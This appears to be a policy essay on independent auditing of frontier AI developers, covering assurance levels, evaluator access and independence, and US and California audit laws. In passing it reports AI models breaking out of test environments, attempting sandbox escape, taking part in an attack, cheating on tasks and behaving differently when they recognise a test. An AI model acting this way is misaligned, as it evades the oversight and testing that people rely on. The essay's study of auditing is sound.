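| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of a model, with some filters off; a few internal documents and interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in policy | Abilities that take skill to bring out; practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; about $1 million or more | Some access to the model's inner workings; logs, decision records and past incidents; interviews across several teams | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud |
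| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to every model; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; sabotaged hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Records that show any tampering; hardware checks; surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

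At AAL-1 the auditor accepts most of what the company says without checking it. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model being examined is the one customers use. The auditor can then confirm that the company followed its release rule for that model, but still has to assume that the sample is representative and that nobody is actively lying.

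An AAL-3 auditor reviews big decisions as the company makes them, and the findings lapse automatically after a material change. This works if the monitoring is sound and at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is meant for someone who expects the company to cheat, such as a government checking that a rival country is keeping to an AI agreement.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments, and they were very uncertain about this forecast.

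Companies worry more about leaks than about the cost of an audit, because an auditor with full access could lose or steal the model. An audit costing five million dollars a year would take 0.025 per cent of the hypothetical developer's revenue. To reduce the risk of leaks, the auditor can work on the company's premises, or run tests inside a sealed computing environment that hides the model from the auditor and the tests from the company. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried the second method, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

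### What outside evaluators get today

AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had achieved by the end of 2025, according to Brundage and colleagues. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first examples. Most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer, and they usually tested a model once instead of following it as it changed.

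NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, got four business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model before its release, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to, and narrowed its assessment. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the abilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

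An evaluator may also depend on the company for computing power. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). That is as much as an AAL-1 audit might cost. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. That model may have been the best tool available, but if models in a family share a blind spot, the investigation could have it too.

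Embedded evaluators are meant to solve the problems of time and access. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. NPR calls this the field's first such partnership, and notes that Accenture has a separate business deal to promote Anthropic's products. OpenAI's commitment was much weaker. By the end of September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he was interested in a similar arrangement. Both companies had also promised by then to do more with outside evaluators.

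"Employee-like" access can mean very different things. In early July, an evaluator embedded at OpenAI with a staff badge but no link to the incident responders would have known no more about the agents' message board than the company's uninformed leaders did. A useful agreement would therefore list the incident channels, test records and release meetings open to the evaluator. It would also specify who can remove the evaluator and whom the evaluator may report to outside the company. In September, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators asked companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to leave those groups in full control of what they publish.

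### What testing can and cannot show

One successful test is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous, but failed attempts don't prove that it can't, since a cleverer prompt or another week of work might have succeeded. Finding nothing in four days of testing is therefore weak evidence of safety, however good the testers are.

Rare behaviour is especially hard to rule out. If a model tried to leave its sandbox in 0.3 per cent of tasks, the chance of seeing no attempts in 1,000 tests would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An auditor who runs 1,000 tests and sees no attempts can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 0.3 per cent. A company that ran a million similar tasks could still see almost 3,000 attempts.

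An auditor who reads only a sample of old records can also miss rare incidents. Anthropic's first review found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. If each had left its traces in a single run, an auditor who read the records of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of finding even one. Auditors can improve the odds by searching all the records with software, but Anthropic did that and still missed a fourth incident at first.

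The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in the test as it does in ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of a test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from one model to a system and then to several agents working together, because each step adds sources of variation. Models are also getting better at recognising tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where they believe no one is watching or controlling them.

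Testing is still useful. Government evaluators in Britain and the United States have found faults that developers then fixed before release. Testing has also produced what Mallen now considers fairly strong evidence that when current models cheat on a task, they are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. But an honest report on a single model will normally describe what the evaluator tried, for how long and with which safeguards on, without calling the model safe.

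### The FRONTIER Act's two audits

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to undergo a compliance audit and an adequacy assessment. The compliance audit would apply to any frontier developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, such a developer would hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had substantially complied with its own safety framework.

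The auditor would have access to unredacted records, systems and staff, though the company could require the auditor to work on its premises and take no copies. In the report, the auditor would have to explain any material departure from the framework and assess the company's internal controls, including how the company had empowered the senior staff responsible for the framework. The lead auditor would sign the report to certify the results, and the company would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

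A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed IVO. The IVO would judge whether the company's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards were adequate, including for models that the company used only internally. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the company at the same time, so management could not tone it down first. A senior member of the IVO would certify that the report was accurate and left out nothing material.

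Under the bill, the company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would correct any faults, and the IVO would have seven more to say whether that was enough. The government would receive the company's response and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of the original report. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have to send a supplementary report within seven days of reaching that conclusion. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

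An IVO would have 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce. That period would start when the IVO reached its decision, not when the evidence appeared, so an IVO that took a month to decide could still meet the deadline.

The bill's criterion for adequate safeguards is the weakest part of its design. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An expert in AI testing can estimate some of the risk, but has no special ability to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass deaths. Each IVO would also propose its own tests and methods for the Under Secretary to approve. This would let the methods improve quickly, but two IVOs might reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

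The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding any of the following:

- The plan it submitted to get the licence was materially misleading or inaccurate.
- It departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work.
- A change had compromised its independence from the AI industry.
- Models it had verified did not have acceptable safeguards.
- New technology had made its methods obsolete.
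- It had failed to meet its other duties under the bill.

An IVO that verified a model with inadequate safeguards could keep its licence if it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives IVOs a strong reason to report faults. It may also encourage them to write long lists of minor warnings, mainly to protect themselves, in which a serious warning is easy to overlook. Since the bill would shield licensed IVOs from most lawsuits, losing the licence would be the main penalty for bad work. The Under Secretary might hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three IVOs existed and the largest developers needed them.

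The first report from these assessments might arrive about two years after the bill became law, even if the first licence came immediately after the licensing rules. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write those rules. The largest developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to retain an IVO, which could take six months to report.

### California's laws on auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that regulate who may assess AI systems but do not require any developer to hire an assessor.

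SB 813 creates a voluntary status, independent verification organisation (IVO), for the most expert auditors. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for recognising IVOs. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical experts, uses sound methods and is independent of the companies it assesses. It must also write procedures for suspending IVOs that take into account misleading reports, conflicts of interest, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity.

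AB 1405 applies to anyone who audits compliance with California's AI laws. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that these auditors must register with the state from 1 January 2029. They must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the company in the previous 12 months. In an executive order on 18 September, Governor Newsom moved some of the deadlines in AB 1405 and another law forward by about a year.

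An earlier version of SB 813 distinguished more directly between compliance and adequacy. It would have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more advanced standards for safety, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law has no commission, and the agency will draw on existing standards and working groups. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still objected that California was setting up its own auditing rules before national and international standards were ready, while OpenAI supported both laws (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)). The alliance has a point about duplication, but an international standard could take years.

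The September order also set up a group of four outside experts to advise on stronger rules. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state published on 18 November, mainly recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Licensed IVOs would turn the standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The state could revoke the licence of an IVO that lacked sufficient expertise or independence, and might assign auditors to companies itself (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

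This would turn a system for recognising good auditors into a requirement to use them. It would need new legislation, which California's legislators can introduce when they return on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly after taking office in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

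### What an auditor would see of the early release

In the invented case, the terms of the audit mainly determine whether an auditor sees the safety team's warning before the release on day 0. The table assumes the FRONTIER Act is in force and the company has spent enough on AI to need an IVO.

| Auditor | What the auditor would see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator testing the model | The model's behaviour, and the warning only if management shares it | Before day 0 |
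| Yearly compliance auditor | The warning and the record of the decision | As late as day 365 |
| IVO preparing its regular report | The warning, if the IVO asks for the right records | As late as day 182 |
| IVO with a standing request for all safety objections | The warning | Before day 0 |
| Embedded evaluator working with the safety team | The warning, and probably the discussions that led to it | Before day 0 |

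The outside evaluator might find a dangerous ability that the safety team had not yet tested for. But if the evaluator found nothing dangerous in a week or two of testing, that would be little evidence about the work the team still had to do.

The compliance auditor would have a full account of what happened, but perhaps nine months after the safety team had finished. The auditor would report a material breach if the company's framework required the head of safety's written approval, but might have to report compliance if the framework only required management to consider the safety team's advice.

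The IVO could go further and say that a framework that allowed this release was inadequate. But under the bill, the company has to provide records when the IVO asks for them, so the IVO needs a standing request for safety objections. If it has one and concludes on day 0 that its last favourable report no longer holds, the government would receive a supplementary report by day 7. The company would have until day 14 to propose a remedy, the IVO until day 21 to judge it, and the company until day 28 to send the government its formal response. Customers could use the model throughout, unless the Secretary issued an emergency order.

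An embedded evaluator would probably be the first to know, but could do little if the contract allowed reports only to the managers who wanted the release. California's current laws would not require the developer to have an auditor.

Whoever commissions the audit can use the contract to close most of these gaps. The contract should require the safety team to send the auditor every written objection on the day it goes to management, and the company to hold the release until the auditor has reported to the board on that objection.

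## Judging an audit: independence, and checking a decision against owning it

An auditor who reads the safety team's warning may still play it down to keep the client. Better rules on payment and access can make that less likely. But even if the auditor is honest, management decides whether to release the model, and a good report can make a bad decision easier to defend.

### How a client bends a report

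When a company chooses and pays its auditor, auditors who deliver bad news tend to lose work to those who don't. Even if nobody asks for a false report, an auditor can favor the company by picking an easier test, calling a fault minor, or accepting an explanation that should have been questioned further. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, sees a parallel with bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted (Jefferson Public Radio).

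Even an evaluator who takes no fee needs the company's permission to see an unreleased model, and so depends on being invited back. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research have admitted that a related worry influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face incident. They feared deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, though they stood by their findings. Their reasoning is understandable, since a harsh report that ended such investigations could leave the public knowing less. But readers can't tell how much this worry softened the report.

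The best-known failure of auditor independence involved Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and inflating its profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting and other work for Enron. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen ignored Enron's misconduct rather than upset a valuable client. Congress then barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to companies they audit and created a public body to inspect audit firms, but companies still pay for their own audits.

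### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on payment rules for auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily have had to hire an audit firm, which measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Existing safeguards required auditors to have relevant degrees and renew their certification every two years, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

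These rules did not produce honest audits. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $510) on average for an audit, while a thorough audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half the plants under the old rules and made four changes for the other 233:

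- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year.
- Other experts repeated the measurements after a random 20 per cent of visits, usually within about a week. The auditors knew this could happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate third of auditors received 35,000 rupees per plant, the middle third 40,000 and the most accurate third 52,500.

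Under the old rules, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, but only 19 per cent of the repeat measurements did. Under the new rules the figures were 39 and 14 per cent, so auditors still understated their readings, but much less. According to the version of the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, auditors became 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. Plants also cut their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the worst polluters.

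Duflo and colleagues also arranged for some plants to receive about four government inspections a year instead of two. In their preliminary analysis, the extra inspections had no significant effect on pollution. They suggest that plants had little reason to respond because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

The experiment made all four changes at once, and the new fee was nearly double what plants usually paid, so we can't tell which change had the most effect. The audits also covered something a second expert could measure again a few days later, so the experiment is a better guide to compliance audits than to adequacy assessments, which depend more on judgement. Random assignment would also be harder in AI, where only a few organisations have the necessary skills.

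### AI evaluators and their clients

Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator shows how easily business ties arise between an evaluator and the company it assesses. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture therefore has a stake in the success of the models it will assess. Anthropic will also pay for the assessments directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

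The AI researchers and evaluators who asked for broader access in a September open letter also wrote that, to be independent, an evaluator should not be owned by an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings. Accenture's sales partnership appears to break the rule on other business. In Anthropic's defence, few organisations could have supplied enough staff quickly, and the company says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

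METR avoids this problem by relying on donations. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation (CNBC (2026)). But METR accepts free access and computing credits from the companies it studies. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Tom's Guide reports that METR disclosed in its summary of its tests on Claude Opus 5.5 that Anthropic could review and edit the text, although METR approved the final version.

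The right to publish has been harder to settle than payment. Two unnamed people told Reuters that as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its internal systems and agreed not to veto their findings (Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*).

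On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other groups. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve who is on the assessors' teams and choose which employees the assessors interview. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the work but points out that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

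The table compares some of the terms at the two companies.

| Evaluator | Subject | Right to publish | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Needs no approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval | More limited than METR's |
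| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI chooses the staff it interviews |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results on models used only internally | OpenAI approves the models, documents and staff |

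The restriction on Transluce matters because it would cover models like the one behind the Hugging Face break-in. Under Apollo's agreement, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. More usefully, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

The fourth group, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it more like a contractor than an auditor. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. A rule against owning an evaluator would not cover an evaluator that hopes to sell itself to a client. A contract could ban any such sale for some years after the audit.

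### Other ways to pay

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution they estimate at $10 million to $50 million a year. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, and assessors would move to a different company after a set period.

This would work only if the contributors could not control the fund. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, should start it. With so few large contributors, one that threatened to leave the fund could have as much influence as a company that threatened to change auditors. A compulsory levy would remove that threat, but someone would still have to protect the fund from political interference.

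Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves particular attention because an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But an insurer's losses are capped by the policy, so one that has promised to pay at most $1 billion has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $10 billion or $100 billion. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, because there is still little evidence on how well the alternatives work.

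None of these models gives an auditor access. If the company can refuse to let in the auditor the fund chose, it keeps much of the power it had when it paid for the audit. A law that changes who pays should also require the company to give the auditor access.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him only orally, and without details, that he was dismissed for his communication with METR. He believed the real reason was that he had been raising safety concerns. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he was speaking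 too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals pretextual (KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026)).

OpenAI, by contrast, said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described in their public letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it was still committed to embedding outside assessors. It gave no further details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*).

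The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and working with an auditor doesn't entitle an employee to share everything. But either way, the remaining staff have reason to be careful around outsiders. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones.

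An audit contract can reduce this fear by listing what staff may tell the auditor and committing the company not to punish anyone for sharing it. It can also require the company to give the auditor written reasons before removing an employee who has been helping with the audit. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which would also help, because an employee will say less if a manager chose the interviewees.

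### New York's audits of hiring software

A requirement to hire an independent auditor achieves little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. Employers that use such software must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

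For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13.

The missing reports do not prove that the other employers broke the law, which applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Each employer decides whether its own software does, so an outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that had no duty under it. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, meaning the software selected each group more than 80 per cent as often as the group it selected most. US officials often use that figure as a rough test for discrimination. Employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

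The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The city's helpline also misdirected three quarters of the test calls they made about the law.

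Applicants rarely know that software has rejected them, so enforcement that relies on complaints will find very few violations. A law on AI audits should instead apply above a threshold that officials can check, such as revenue or computing power, as the FRONTIER Act would. The regulator can then list the companies that must file a report and treat a missing report as a violation.

### Whose decision it is

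Suppose all these problems are solved, and the developer in the invented case has an honest, expert auditor whom it neither chose nor paid. In financial auditing, even such an auditor is responsible only for an opinion on the company's accounts, while management is responsible for the accounts themselves. US rules also bar auditors from acting as managers of a client or auditing their own work.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) divides responsibility the same way. It describes the safety of the company's models as "our responsibility" and says that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. This is the right principle, but it doesn't specify who inside the company answers for a particular release.

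An auditor usually sees decisions after management has made them, or examines only a sample. If the invented developer's framework requires management only to consider the safety team's advice, even an honest auditor may have to report compliance. Management could then release the model 90 days early and tell customers that an independent auditor had found the company compliant.

The report could also help directors in court. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on experts they have chosen with reasonable care. Directors need this protection because they can't check every technical question themselves. But the rule also encourages a board to ask the auditor a narrow question and treat the answer as if it settled a broader one. The auditor can make this harder by stating prominently that the report does not assess whether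 the model is safe to release, and by describing any warning that management overrode.

When a company hires an outside inspector, each may be able to point to the other if something goes wrong. In September 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, certified that the mining company Vale's waste dam near Brumadinho, Brazil, was stable. The dam collapsed four months later and killed about 270 people. Vale pointed to the certificates from outside specialists, while TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility. Koivula and Tlaie present the German inspection associations from which TÜV SÜD descends as a model for AI. They have some reason to, since those associations made steam boilers much safer, but a company can also excuse itself more convincingly when its inspector is respected.

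Management and the auditor can also become less careful when they rely on each other. Suppose each misses one serious fault in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated. Together they miss only one in a hundred. If each relaxes because the other is also checking, and now misses four in ten, together they miss 16 in a hundred. That is worse than a single careful check, which would miss ten in a hundred.

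### Publication, referral and a veto

Supporters of audits can reply that an auditor doesn't need to own a decision to change it, and Gujarat is good evidence for this. The auditors there could not close or fine a plant, yet plants polluted less when the reports became more accurate. But the regulator received those reports and could impose penalties, and pollution is ongoing, so a plant can reduce it after an audit. A report on an AI model may come too late if the company has already released the model's weights.

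A duty to refer serious problems to a regulator is more useful before a release, because it gives the evidence to someone who can stop the release. It also leaves the auditor free to judge the decision later. But auditors may be reluctant to report a client. Since 1995, US law has required financial auditors to make sure the securities regulator learns of serious illegal acts if the company's board fails to deal with them. Auditors made only about 30 such reports in roughly the first seven years, a period that included the fraud at Enron.

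The FRONTIER Act's referral duty for IVOs applies only if the assessor concludes that catastrophe is imminent, which is a judgement open to much doubt. A drafter could add a trigger that doesn't depend on that judgement, for example by requiring the auditor to inform the regulator whenever management overrides a written objection from the company's safety team. The auditor in the invented case would then have to report the early release, however confident management was.

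A veto over releases would give the auditor the most power, letting it hold this model back until the safety team had finished. But an auditor that approves a release becomes partly responsible for it. If evidence of danger appeared a month later, the auditor would have to admit its own mistake as well as management's. Drug regulation has had a similar problem. In 2004 David Graham, a safety scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration, told the Senate that there was an inherent conflict of interest because the office that approved new drugs also decided what to do when they proved dangerous.

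Giving the auditor a veto also gives management a better excuse, because managers can say the auditor agreed. An auditor that earns $5 million a year from an audit couldn't compensate the victims of a disaster, so it might refuse too many safe models. If it depended on the client for work, it might instead approve too many dangerous ones.

Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where the people at any station can hold the launch by calling "no-go". This is a good reason to give several people the power to stop a release. But the people at those stations are part of the launch team, so nobody would ask them to review the launch independently afterwards. If lawmakers want an outside veto, they should give it to the regulator or a separate body and let the auditor examine how that body used it.

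A temporary hold is a reasonable compromise. The auditor could delay a release until the board had answered the auditor's objections in writing, for up to 14 days, and the board would then have to decide. The delay would cost the developer about $77 million, based on the earlier estimate of the new model's sales. The law should also specify that an auditor's decision not to use the hold is not evidence that a release was safe. Otherwise management could cite that decision in its defence.

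The company should record who made the final decision, so that a legal duty can attach to a named officer. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. An outsider could use that number to judge an audit too. If an auditor has objected to 20 releases and the company has changed none of them, management is probably treating the audit as a formality.

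## Writing a legal duty for a named officer

A legal duty on a named officer makes a particular person answer for a bad decision. An audit can expose the decision and a fine can make it expensive, but neither holds an individual responsible. Tsetis, who cofounded the hair-growth supplement company Nutrafol, argues for such duties from his own experience. He writes that his legal responsibility for the supplements' safety kept him awake at night. In his account, managers can learn what to test from a safety checklist, but personal exposure makes them worry about what the list leaves out. He considers responsibility that stops at the company to be merely an expense.

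This is a founder's view of his own good behaviour, so it is weak evidence that personal duties work. He is also an investor in Anthropic and xAI, so he stands to gain from the consumer trust he expects such duties to create. But his comparison with financial reporting is hard to answer, because an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable, while one who ignores a safety warning usually risks nothing similar.

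Anyone drafting a legal duty for a named officer must decide which officer it falls on, which decisions it covers, what standard of fault applies, what the sanction is, and who enforces it. Existing laws differ on all five points.

### Britain's senior managers regime

Britain wrote the most complete model of such a duty for its banks after the 2008 financial crisis. A parliamentary commission found in 2013 that top bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or blaming collective decisions. The Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016 and now covers most financial firms, makes both excuses harder to use.

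A firm normally needs a regulator's approval before it gives someone a senior management post. Its application includes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business that this person will manage. The regulators also list responsibilities, such as preventing financial crime, that a firm must assign to a senior manager. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could still do serious harm are fit for their jobs.

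If a bank then breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager only if it proves that the breach happened in that manager's area and that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it. It does not have to prove that the manager intended the breach or knew about it. The regulator can fine the manager or ban them from the industry, and the manager can challenge the decision before an independent tribunal. The fine usually starts from a share of the manager's pay, up to 40 per cent for the most serious breaches. The firm may not pay the fine or insure against it.

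Senior managers must also tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. Under the same rule, an officer at an AI company would probably have to pass on the safety team's warning without being asked.

All this takes a lot of paperwork, and the government is now reducing it. Since 24 April 2026, a firm that needs a stand-in has had 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can do the job until the regulator decides. The FCA (the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators) says the stand-in must follow the senior managers' conduct rules in the meantime. Mondaq reports that ministers also want fewer posts to need advance approval and want to remove the statutory requirements for statements of responsibilities. An AI law could probably do without advance approval, which would take up scarce experts' time. It should keep the statement, because it stops a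 manager from saying afterwards that the problem was someone else's responsibility.

### Signed certifications under Sarbanes-Oxley

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign a certification for every quarterly and annual report. They certify that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. They also certify that they have assessed the company's controls and told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers.

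An executive who knowingly certifies a report that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the executive did so wilfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years. The Securities and Exchange Commission can also bring civil cases.

Requiring a signature can change behaviour well before anyone breaks the law. A chief executive who has to sign will want evidence from subordinates, and many chief executives make their subordinates sign similar statements. An AI version could require the chief executive to certify every quarter that the company had followed its safety framework. But a certificate covers a company's reports rather than its decisions, so in the invented case, a chief executive who openly disclosed the early release would have certified nothing false.

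### Liability without intent in food and drug law

American prosecutors can convict an executive of some food and drug offences without proving that the executive knew about them. This rule, called the responsible corporate officer doctrine, comes from two Supreme Court cases.

Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and repackaged them. Some of its shipments were mislabelled or below the required strength. He had no personal part in those shipments, but the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1943 because he had a responsible share in the business that led to them.

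John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about them. Park gave the problem to a subordinate, and inspectors found rodents again in 1972. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction in 1975, holding that an officer is guilty if their position gave them the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and they did not. The main defence, as Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, is that the officer was powerless to prevent the violation.

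Park's fine was $250 in total, and the maximum prison term for a first offence without intent is one year. The law also covers food supplements, so Tsetis worked under it at Nutrafol. The law suits warehouses because people know how to keep rats out of them. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a frontier model is safe, so a court could convict AI officers under the same rule for failures that no competent person would have prevented.

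### Directors' duties in Delaware, and a claim about the Accord

Delaware company law imposes a much weaker duty, but it already applies to several of the leading AI developers. In the *Caremark* case of 1996, a judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system for monitoring whether the company is obeying the law. Under later rulings, directors can breach this duty by having no such system or by consciously ignoring its warnings. The person suing must show bad faith, not just carelessness.

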